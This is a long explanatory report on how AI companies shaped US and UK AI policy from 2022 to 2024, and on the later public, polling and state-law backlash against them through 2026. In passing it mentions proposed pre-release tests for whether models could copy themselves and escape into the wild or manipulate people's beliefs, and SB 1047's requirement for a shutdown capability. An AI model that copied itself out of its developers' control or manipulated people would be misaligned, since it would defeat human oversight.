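# The public and political backlash against AI companies, and how they lost control of the debate over AI policy

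## How AI companies set the terms of the debate, 2022 to 2024

The backlash against AI companies is the organised, legal and electoral opposition to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which build the most capable AI, and to their main investors and data center partners. It arose mostly in the United States and mostly in 2025 and 2026. From late 2022 until 2024, a few of these companies largely set the terms on which governments and the public discussed advanced AI. By the end of 2026, voters, local councils, state governments, courts, both US parties and some of the companies' own staff were setting those terms.

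"Control of the narrative" can be made more specific by dividing it into four things that leave a record: which AI issues people discuss, what terms they use, whose evidence they rely on, and where the issues are settled. A company controls all four if it picks the topic of a hearing, supplies the vocabulary, holds the only test results and sits with the officials who draft the rule. Framing, which is part of the second, means presenting an issue so that one consideration, such as rivalry with China, decides how people judge it.

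Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and pre-release review is government examination of such a model before the public can use it. Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the industry they should govern. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, whichever side they take. Concern about AI rose in US polls during 2023, well before it decided any election. Preemption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The word "moratorium" has two uses with opposite targets. A state-law moratorium is a proposed federal ban on states making or enforcing their own AI laws for a set period, and a data center moratorium is a temporary halt by a town,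 county or state on building new data centers.

In 2023 the companies wanted different things from Washington. OpenAI asked for a federal licence for the most powerful models, and Microsoft, its largest investor, also publicly supported licensing (O'Brien and Miller, 2023, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, endorsed a role for government but declined to give details. Meta had made its Llama 2 model free to the public and wanted lawmakers to protect such open models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, presented itself as the company most alert to AI's dangers. Elon Musk, who announced xAI in July 2023, called for a regulator to act as a "referee". IBM, an older firm that sells to businesses, opposed licences and wanted rules only on risky uses.

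### ChatGPT and two open letters

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, with no legal duty to show it to a regulator first. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, later defended early release as a safety measure at a Senate hearing, arguing that it gives society time to learn the limits of weak systems before strong ones arrive (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). The argument has some merit, but early release also meant that the public debate began when OpenAI chose, and about a product that OpenAI knew far more about than anyone else. OpenAI reported that it had evaluated its next model, GPT-4, for more than six months before releasing it in March 2023, but it did not disclose the training data. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, complained to the senators that outsiders therefore had no good way to study the model's biases.

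The first big attempt to take control of the debate away from the companies came within days of GPT-4's release. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs would not, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter also raised concerns about propaganda, the automation of jobs and the loss of human control, and said decisions this important "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." It called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits and liability for harm.

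The open letter calling for a pause eventually collected 31,810 signatures. Fortune (2023) listed Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI firms, Stability AI and Conjecture, among the early signatories. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern machine learning, also signed, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. No lab paused, and Musk started his own AI lab within four months.

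AI company leaders did sign the next statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. IT Brew (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's chief technology officer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed two scientists first, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Yann LeCun, who shared that award with them and led AI research at Meta, did not sign.

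The one-sentence May statement left out the March letter's concerns about jobs, propaganda and liability, and it proposed no remedies. Its brevity allowed people to sign who agreed only on the danger, which is a respectable reason for keeping it short. It also allowed company heads to express grave concern without accepting any obligations.

### Altman asks the Senate for rules

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a public hearing on AI regulation with three witnesses: Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. No union, artist or civil rights group testified. The senators were friendly. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, thanked the company witnesses for meeting privately with senators to help guide their work. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large corporations ever coming before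 the Senate to plead for regulation.

Altman asked for a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape into the wild, and independent auditors would check compliance. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line should fall, Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power that went into a model, but he would have preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Smaller companies and open-source researchers would be exempt.

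Senator Mazie Hirono asked Altman how a licensing scheme could deal with things like a fake image of Donald Trump's arrest that had gone viral. Altman replied that licensing was meant for what models might do on the way to artificial general intelligence, not for what they could do at the time. Artificial general intelligence means AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The rule OpenAI was asking for would therefore have placed little burden on anything it then sold.

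He was vaguer about existing products. When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked him to commit not to train on songwriters' copyrighted work without their consent, he mentioned conversations with artists but made no commitment. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked him whether a person harmed by ChatGPT could sue OpenAI, he said the question was beyond his legal expertise, but he accepted that companies should bear clear responsibility.

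The senators brought up elections, local newspapers, music, children and layoffs themselves, and several said that Congress had failed on social media and should not fail again. Marcus went further than Altman, calling for a cabinet-level organisation and a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs. Montgomery told an incredulous Graham that no new agency was necessary. But the licensing agency was the proposal that gained momentum. The law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency that day. Senator John Kennedy even asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman said that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

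### The White House commitments

The executive branch moved faster than Congress and relied more on the companies. According to the White House fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. Harris met separately with consumer, labor and civil rights leaders in July. On 21 July Biden announced promises from seven companies: the four from the May meeting plus Amazon, Meta and Inflection, a chatbot start-up. The companies' representatives at the announcement were all executives, according to *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023).

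The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments by AI companies. The companies would attack their own models to find dangers before release (red-teaming), share information about risks with each other and with governments, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. They would reward outsiders who found flaws, mark AI-made audio and images, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. They also promised to research social risks and to use AI on problems like cancer and climate change.

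Under the scope clause, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already on the market. The text listed GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among the models that were not powerful enough to be covered. Most of the promises therefore did not apply to current products, and neither would Altman's licence have. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the clause to cover models more powerful than each company's own best model.

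The eight promises do not mention copyright, legal liability or the electricity that data centers consume, and they devote two words to children. O'Brien and Miller noted that the document named no auditor. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, noted that it also lacked an explicit rule on how bad test results should affect release decisions.

Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how far the companies had kept their promises. It split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 eventual signatories using documents public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

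These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but kept quiet about it would also get a zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is significant for security, where secrecy has real uses. They deliberately used the companies' own documents so that each firm controlled its own score. But nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the promises, so there was no independent record to compare with those documents, and the debate relied on the companies' own evidence.

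### Closed doors in the Senate, a guest list at Bletchley

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the first of a series of private "AI Insight Forums" on 13 September 2023, with the press and public excluded. Almost two dozen executives, advocates and sceptics attended, and Schumer told Axios (2023) that more than 60 senators came to the morning session. The executives included Altman, Musk, Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. VentureBeat reported that the Writers Guild, the union federation AFL-CIO and the Motion Picture Association also attended.

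Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* that each guest had three minutes to speak on a subject of their choice, followed by a group discussion. Musk and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, brought up threats to human existence. Zuckerberg talked about open models, Bill Gates about feeding the hungry, and IBM's chief executive spoke against licences. Deborah Raji, who studies bias in algorithms and was the only academic invited, tried to bring the discussion back to harms already happening. When Schumer asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, everyone raised a hand, but this didn't commit them to any particular policy.

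Confino (2023) observed in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* that the advice largely matched the interests of the companies giving it. Senators from both parties criticized the meeting. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend what he called "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age," and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that senators sat there and asked no questions. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the industry's power, put the combined wealth of those in the room at $550 billion and doubted that such a group could represent the public.

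Raji, though, thought Schumer's organisers had taken care to make the forum balanced. Hawley's bill with Blumenthal contained much the same licensing idea that Altman had brought to the Senate in May, so even the senators who most disliked the forum were working from policy options that a company had helped to write. None of these options became law. In May 2024 Schumer's group published a policy roadmap, whose headline figure was $32 billion a year for AI research.

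The British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, was the first international forum for the idea of frontier risk. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry and related organisations on the guest list, half of them headquartered in the United States. Twenty-eight governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, according to ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the signatories represented most of the world's population and economy.

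More than 100 organisations had already protested in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, which Cantwell-Corn (2023) presented in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories included the British and American union federations, Amnesty International and Mozilla. They said the summit's agenda left out workers fired by an algorithm, people whose postcode counted against them in a loan application, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and artists and small businesses losing ground to a few large firms.

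The organisers had included some critics. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, and AI Now also supported the letter. The letter's criticism that the involvement of such groups had been "selective and limited" is harder to dismiss than a claim of total exclusion would be. A union gains very little from attending a meeting that discusses only frontier AI. Vice President Harris made a similar point in London that week, saying that people already being harmed by AI systems might feel those threats as existential too.

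### Distraction and capture

Critics have since turned these episodes into a general accusation with two parts, the first of which is that AI companies distracted people from present harms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the European watchdog AlgorithmWatch, compares AI executives with the tobacco industry of the 1950s. Cigarette makers responded to damaging evidence by asking for more research, and he argues that AI companies responded by pointing to a bigger future danger, which made discrimination and deepfakes look small and which only the builders seemed able to manage. He notes that official documents on AI from Washington in 2016 and Brussels in 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks. In September 2023, the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction sentence and, seconds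 later, praised the voluntary American commitments.

Licensing can also lead to regulatory capture. Lawyers, tests and audits cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so a start-up may be unable to afford a licence that a rich firm can. The licensing agency needs staff who understand the models, and most such people work for the companies it would license. The agency therefore borrows its standards from the firms it supervises, and those standards keep their rivals out. Smaller competitors were already raising this concern in July 2023, as O'Brien and Miller reported. The AI Now Institute argues that something similar later happened without any licence. It says that the focus on catastrophic risk drew governments and companies closer together, and that the new American and British AI Safety Institutes developed testing standards with firms such as Anthropic and the data supplier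 Scale AI.

The distraction story is weak as an account of motive. Kayser-Bril has no evidence of a plan and thinks it more likely that executives noticed a story that worked. The chiefs of the three leading labs did not sign the pause letter, his main evidence, and it contained demands that would have hurt them badly. The chief scientist at Meta, one of the largest companies in the field, thought the extinction talk was wrong. The scientists who led the warning had little to gain from it. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Bengio is an academic who had asked for audits, liability and new regulators when he signed the letter in March. The talk of extinction also did not stop the European Union from adopting its AI Act in 2024, which includes rules on biometric surveillance and automated hiring.

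This account describes effects better than intentions. The summit, the commitments and the licence proposal all directed official effort at models that did not yet exist. They mentioned electricity, jobs and children only briefly, though these subjects later brought crowds to town meetings and parents to court.

One way to tell sincere fear of AI from fear voiced for advantage is to see who still supports a rule when it is about to become binding. California provided such a test in 2024.

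### SB 1047 and the turn to China

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, a size that no model was publicly known to have reached. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write and follow a safety plan and build in a way to shut the model down. The developer could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for instance through a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid. The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. It protected employees who raised concerns and let the state attorney general sue companies that broke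 the rules.

SB 1047 was a milder version of what OpenAI had asked for, and it covered the dangers OpenAI had named. In his testimony, Altman had proposed a threshold based on computing power, safety standards aimed at dangerous capabilities, independent audits, and an agency that could put a company out of business. The bill included the first three in some form. It did not require a licence, and by August lawmakers had dropped a planned state division for frontier models.

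OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed California's SB 1047. They argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should set any rules for frontier models. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, publicly criticized the bill, and eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that they were worried about "the innovation economy of California." According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI lobbied against the bill fifteen months after Altman, its chief executive, called regulation essential.

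Anthropic took a position in between. After the August changes, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. AI Now calls that waffling. This is a bit harsh, since Anthropic had asked for amendments, got many of them and then shifted its position, but a company that had signed a statement about extinction could perhaps have supported the bill more firmly. Musk supported the bill, against the interest of his own lab. So did Hinton, Bengio and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies.

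The signatories of the extinction statement split when the concern became a specific bill. The best-known scientists supported it, but most of the large companies did not. Neither of the simpler theories explains the companies' position. If they had talked about extinction to win a licensing system that protected them from competitors, they had little reason to fight a law aimed only at the very largest models, although that law would not have kept rivals out either. If they had believed everything they said about the risk, they would have backed the bill or asked for something stronger. A plainer reading is that they were comfortable with regulation as long as it was federal, distant and partly designed by them.

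The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He said that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models in sensitive uses might do as much damage. He had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills that month. The companies had not needed to fight in 2023. This time they won, but they had to do it in a state capital, under public scrutiny, against their own employees and some of the field's most eminent scientists.

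The argument about China also grew in this period, though it did not start with the companies. Graham had told Altman in May 2023 that an international AI body would never work unless it dealt with China, and participants at Schumer's forum discussed staying ahead of China. At that stage, rivalry with China was a reason for shared rules. Altman answered Graham by calling for standards with global effect, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration six months later.

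By the summer of 2024, the same rivalry had become a reason to hold back on regulation. In a *Washington Post* article that July, Altman presented the future as a choice between democratic leadership and authoritarian control of AI, and called for American investment in data centers and energy. A month later, in its letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI cited national security to argue that frontier AI was a federal matter. In October, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a speech that the AI Now Institute interprets as casting the government as an enabler of the frontier companies in order to strengthen the country's position against China. Government officials did as much as executives to promote this view, which suited both groups.

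Framing AI as a contest with a foreign power also shifted the debate to Washington and made a state bill like California's look like interference. Donald Trump took this argument further when he returned to office in January 2025, repealing Biden's AI order in his first days and treating regulation as a way to lose the race. That May, Altman testified again, at a Senate hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (Brookings, 2025) describes his testimony as a reversal of his 2023 position, with no need for regulation. This slightly overstates the change, since he still accepted light federal rules, but he had dropped his call for licensing. Congress was by then considering a ten-year halt to the enforcement of state AI laws. Brookings cited polls in predicting that the public would not accept it.

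## What polls found, 2021 to 2026

By the time Congress took up that halt in 2025, Americans had been wary of AI for about two years. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked US adults every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. It has hardly moved since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

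The jump has fairly exact dates. Pew Research Center (2026) lists the 38% under a survey of 12 to 18 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and the 52% under one that ended on 6 August 2023. GPT-4, the pause letter, the extinction statement, Altman's Senate testimony and the White House commitments all fell in between. Most of the change came out of the middle: the share who were equally concerned and excited dropped by ten points, and the share who were mainly excited by five. (Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but that has no bearing on a jump that happened after 2022.)

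We can't tell from these numbers whether people were frightened by the chatbot or by its makers' talk of extinction. Opinion turned against AI in the same months in which the companies had the most influence over policy, and for two years the shift did them very little harm. When the backlash came, Pew's average was the same as in 2023, so a general change in opinion about AI doesn't explain the backlash well.

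Some other polls did show growing concern about AI. Gallup (2026), polling with Bentley University, found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year. Fox News found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years. Public opinion of AI probably did worsen somewhat before the midterms, although Gallup's figure only returned to roughly its 2023 level.

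### Age and party

Average concern stayed at 52% between 2023 and 2026, but it shifted across age groups. Concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30, the first majority Pew has recorded in that group, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Weighting each group's change by its approximate share of the adult population shows why the average did not move.

| Age | More concerned, 2023 | More concerned, 2026 | Change in points | Share of adults | Effect on the average |
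|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42% | 55% | +13 | 20% | +2.6 |
| 30–49 | 48% | 51% | +3 | 33% | +1.0 |
| 50–64 | 59% | 47% | −12 | 24% | −2.9 |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | −2 | 23% | −0.5 |

The effects add up to about +0.2 points, which disappears in rounding.

The margin of error is 1.8 points for Pew's whole sample and wider for a single age group, but moves of 12 or 13 points are too big to be noise. Aging explains little of the change in the 50 to 64 group. Three of its fifteen birth years changed between the surveys, and if the newcomers held the same views as people in their thirties and forties, that would account for about two of the 12 points. The rest is a real change of view among the middle-aged, and the fall was steady, from 59% to 56%, 52% and then 47%. In an election, these changes should help the companies slightly, if anything, because people in their fifties vote more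 reliably than people in their twenties.

How negative young people are about AI also depends on the question. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from a firm that tests messages for Democrats, found adults under 35 the most optimistic age group about AI's future development, at 47% to 36%. YouGov (2026), polling for *The Economist* in May, found young adults more likely than older ones to think AI would bring gains that benefit everyone, and more likely to worry that it would replace jobs they depend on. Young people seem to expect both more benefit and more harm from AI. Pew asks them to weigh concern against excitement, and since 2024 more have said they are concerned than excited.

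The parties have also moved in opposite directions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, in which 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Over those two years, the share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Views of the government changed even more. The share of Republicans who doubted that it could regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%.

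Much of this is probably because Trump replaced Biden between the two surveys, and people tend to trust the federal government more when their own party runs it. Confidence in the companies followed the same pattern, perhaps because many people had begun to see them as being on Trump's side, though Pew did not ask about that. More than half of Republicans still lacked confidence in the companies.

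Democrats and Republicans are much closer on the speed of AI. In the May poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. They disagree mostly about whom to trust with AI. A Republican politician who wanted to slow it down would have been in line with Republican voters.

### More use, little trust

Americans have taken up chatbots quickly. In Pew's February survey, 49% used them, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, and about a quarter used one every day. Pew changed the question in between, so the size of the rise is approximate, but use clearly grew. The share who had ever used ChatGPT, which Pew measured with the same wording each time, rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025. Yet only 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one. The rest expected equal amounts of good and bad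 or were unsure.

Quinnipiac University (2026) found much the same in March. The share who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27% in a year. But 76% said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, about the same share as before. A comment in Quinnipiac's release calls this contradiction "striking".

People can find chatbots useful and still think AI will be bad for society, because its effect on society depends on what everyone else does with it, including employers and the AI companies. In Pew's data, 30% of adults say chatbots help their productivity and 5% say they hurt it. People lean negative by eight points on AI's effect on their own lives and by 24 points on its effect on society. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a wider gap in an April poll for Fox News. Voters who thought AI hurt outnumbered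 those who thought it helped by five points on daily life, 35 points on jobs and 50 points on privacy.

Some people also use AI without much choice. Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear whether or not people want them. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for work, and presumably some of their employers require it.

Some people who use chatbots also expect AI to be bad for society. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots and 48% expect AI to be bad for society, so at least 14% must do both. Adults with high incomes use chatbots at the same rate, but only 33% of them expect a bad effect, so chatbot use evidently does not determine what people think of AI. Their prospects may matter more, and young adults have become much more pessimistic about AI and jobs since 2024.

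Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters do not trust AI company leaders to decide in society's best interests. In March, Blue Rose asked 2,716 people whether they trusted "leaders in government and the technology industry" when they claimed that AI would create economic productivity that benefits everyone; 36% trusted the claim and 56% did not. When the claim was that AI would not cause widespread job losses, trust fell to 26% and distrust rose to 67%. The question grouped politicians with executives, so the distrust cannot be blamed entirely on the companies, but it still makes it harder for them to reassure the public.

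### How much voters care

These figures all measure which side people take when a pollster raises the subject, not its salience, or how much it matters to them. A voter can think AI is moving too fast without that ever affecting how they vote, donate or spend their free time. Politicians know this, which helps explain why they could ignore the 2023 polls.

NBC News (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March, using one Democratic and one Republican polling firm. Asked to rate their feelings toward a list of names and groups, 26% of voters were positive about AI and 46% were negative. Those ratings were slightly worse than the immigration agency ICE's and slightly better than the Democratic Party's. Voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits by 57% to 34%. More than half of all those surveyed had used an AI tool in the previous two or three months.

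The pollsters also asked voters to choose the most important issue facing the country. Counting first and second choices, 48% picked inflation and the cost of living, 36% threats to democracy, 25% immigration and border security, 24% jobs and the economy, and 21% the cost of health care premiums. AI was not on the list. Voters could name an issue of their own, but only 1% did. People rarely name an issue that a pollster has left out, so this understates how many cared about AI, and some who chose jobs may have had AI in mind. Still, a professional pollster would have listed AI if it had been a leading concern in March.

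Blue Rose did include AI in a list of 39 issues, where it ranked 29th in importance but had risen more than any other issue over the past year. The slide with this ranking doesn't give the sample or the wording, and an issue that starts low has more room to rise. The firm also has a professional interest in the subject, as it advertises in the same deck that populist videos about AI raise support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. That interest would lead it to exaggerate AI's importance, which makes the low rank more believable.

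Results look very different when pollsters ask about AI by itself. *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, by Katie Harbath for the Rainey Center, a think tank, reports that 81% of voters call it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which eight in ten adults wanted the government to give priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. It is easy for respondents to call an issue important when they don't have to weigh it against others, and hardly any will say that a candidate should *not* have a plan. These answers show that voters would welcome rules, but they are weak evidence that anyone would change their vote to get them.

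The same caution applies to forecasts from the companies. The day after the November midterms, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer declared that AI was already the number-one issue of the next presidential election (Lehane (2026), in *2028*). That may prove true, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, points to exit polls as evidence that AI was on voters' minds in the midterms (Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). But nobody can know an election's leading issue two years in advance, and an AI company has an obvious interest in making AI seem important.

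A backlash can happen even when AI is a low priority for most voters nationally. A few hundred determined people can fill a council meeting, and a few families can bring a lawsuit. Tens of millions of others dislike AI without thinking about it much, so an official who sides with the angry minority has little to fear from everyone else. Neither party had won the issue by March, when 20% of voters in NBC's poll said the Republicans would handle AI better, 19% said the Democrats would, and 33% said neither would do a good job. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that few people gave either party an advantage in the Associated Press poll that autumn, too, though 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue.

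### Wording and sponsors

The most common polling question about AI is probably whether it is moving too fast, and the results seem to show opinion shifting sharply from month to month. In early May, YouGov found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, the figure was 65% in a poll of 1,604 adult citizens.

| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
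|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, January | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew), February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| Ortutay and Sanders (AP-NORC), autumn | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The last column explains most of the drop in May. In the first YouGov poll, the three answers add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no way to say they were unsure. In the second, about 12% gave none of the three answers. Among people who gave a definite answer, the share who said "too fast" was a little higher in the second poll, at 74%, so comparing the two headline figures would wrongly suggest that opinion had softened. Pew's 63% becomes 75% on the same basis.

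Not all differences between polls go away like this. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. Half is still a lot, but 71% is the highest of a range of results, which is easy to miss when it is quoted as the public's view.

Blue Rose's January survey, an online poll of 8,559 people, is a clearer example of how wording can affect results. Asked about the long-term impact of AI on society as a whole, 18% of respondents were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. Asked about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. The available answers may also have differed, since those to the society question leave 14% unaccounted for. Critics of AI and AI companies could each accurately cite the result that better supports their position.

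Changing the phrasing of the question moved optimism by 26 points but barely changed pessimism. This suggests that the optimism is not very firmly held, since firm opinions usually don't depend on phrasing. NBC's figures fit with this, with 22% of voters feeling very negative about AI and only 5% very positive. The share of Americans who have heard a lot about AI has risen from 26% in 2022 to 48%, according to Gottfried and colleagues, and they are about as likely to expect a bad effect on society (39%) as those who have heard a little (41%). The hostile opinions therefore look fairly settled and the favourable ones weakly held, though confirming this would require interviewing the same people repeatedly.

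A poll question's wording can also favor one answer. In March, Blue Rose asked 6,594 people to choose between two priorities for the government. One was helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits what tech companies can earn. The other was helping American companies outcompete the world, even if they "profit while eliminating jobs in the US". Respondents chose helping workers by 58% to 20%. Few people will choose an option described as eliminating jobs, though helping workers would probably have won under fairer wording too.

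Advocacy groups sponsor many AI polls. FLI's *AI Principles* (2026), for example, is a poll of 1,004 likely voters from the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, polled voters on the subject three times in 2025. According to the headlines listed in Institute for Family Studies (2026), Americans want AI safeguards "by a 9-to-1 margin" and reject preemption "3-to-1". The drop from nine to three need not mean that anyone changed their mind, because it is much easier to support safeguards than to reject a particular federal law. Ratios also leave out the undecided. Three to one could mean 75% against 25%, or 45% against 15% with the rest unsure. Such polls still have value, because independent pollsters find majorities on the same side. The sponsors' influence shows mostly in how large the majorities are.

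Questions about more powerful future AI tend to get the harshest answers. In Blue Rose's survey, 69% thought that an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study by the communications firm Bryson Gillette in which over half of voters opposed companies building such systems. The AI newsletter Transformer headlined its poll with PF Global "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". What people mean when they say they want a slowdown depends heavily on what they think they would have to give up for it, and the companies and the Trump administration usually mention the US lead over China.

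Both sides of the debate over competing with China can find support in the polls. When the Associated Press poll asked about goals one by one, slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China highly important, far fewer than said the same of human control and protecting workers. But asking people to choose between safety and speed can produce a different result, at least on the right. *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports that Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement split 42% to 42% between making sure AI is safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Most Republicans think AI is moving too fast, but many of Trump's most loyal supporters will accept that speed to avoid losing to China.

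## The attempt to block state AI laws, 2025 to mid-2026

In 2025 the AI companies and the White House used the rivalry with China to argue mainly for preemption, which would replace many state laws with one light national rule. The dispute was largely about whether the states or the federal government would decide AI issues. California's SB 1047 had failed in 2024 only because Governor Newsom vetoed it. Washington looked safer to the companies, and after Trump's return they had strong allies there.

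### The case for one national rule

In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI plan, OpenAI (2025) counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and asked for relief from them. It proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would keep the federal government informed about their models' risks and abilities and, in return, gain protection from state rules on frontier model security, such as those in SB 1047. TechTarget reported that Google asked the White House for much the same thing, complaining of a "chaotic patchwork of state-level rules".

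There is a good case for a national rule. A company trains a frontier model once, offers it everywhere, and can't easily build a separate version for each state. The strictest large state can therefore set the rule for the whole country, even though people elsewhere can't vote there. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that AI "doesn't understand state borders". In a constitutional argument to a House committee, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier wrote that the federal government alone is responsible for the country's economic and political stability, so states don't gain the power to act on such matters just because Congress has not.

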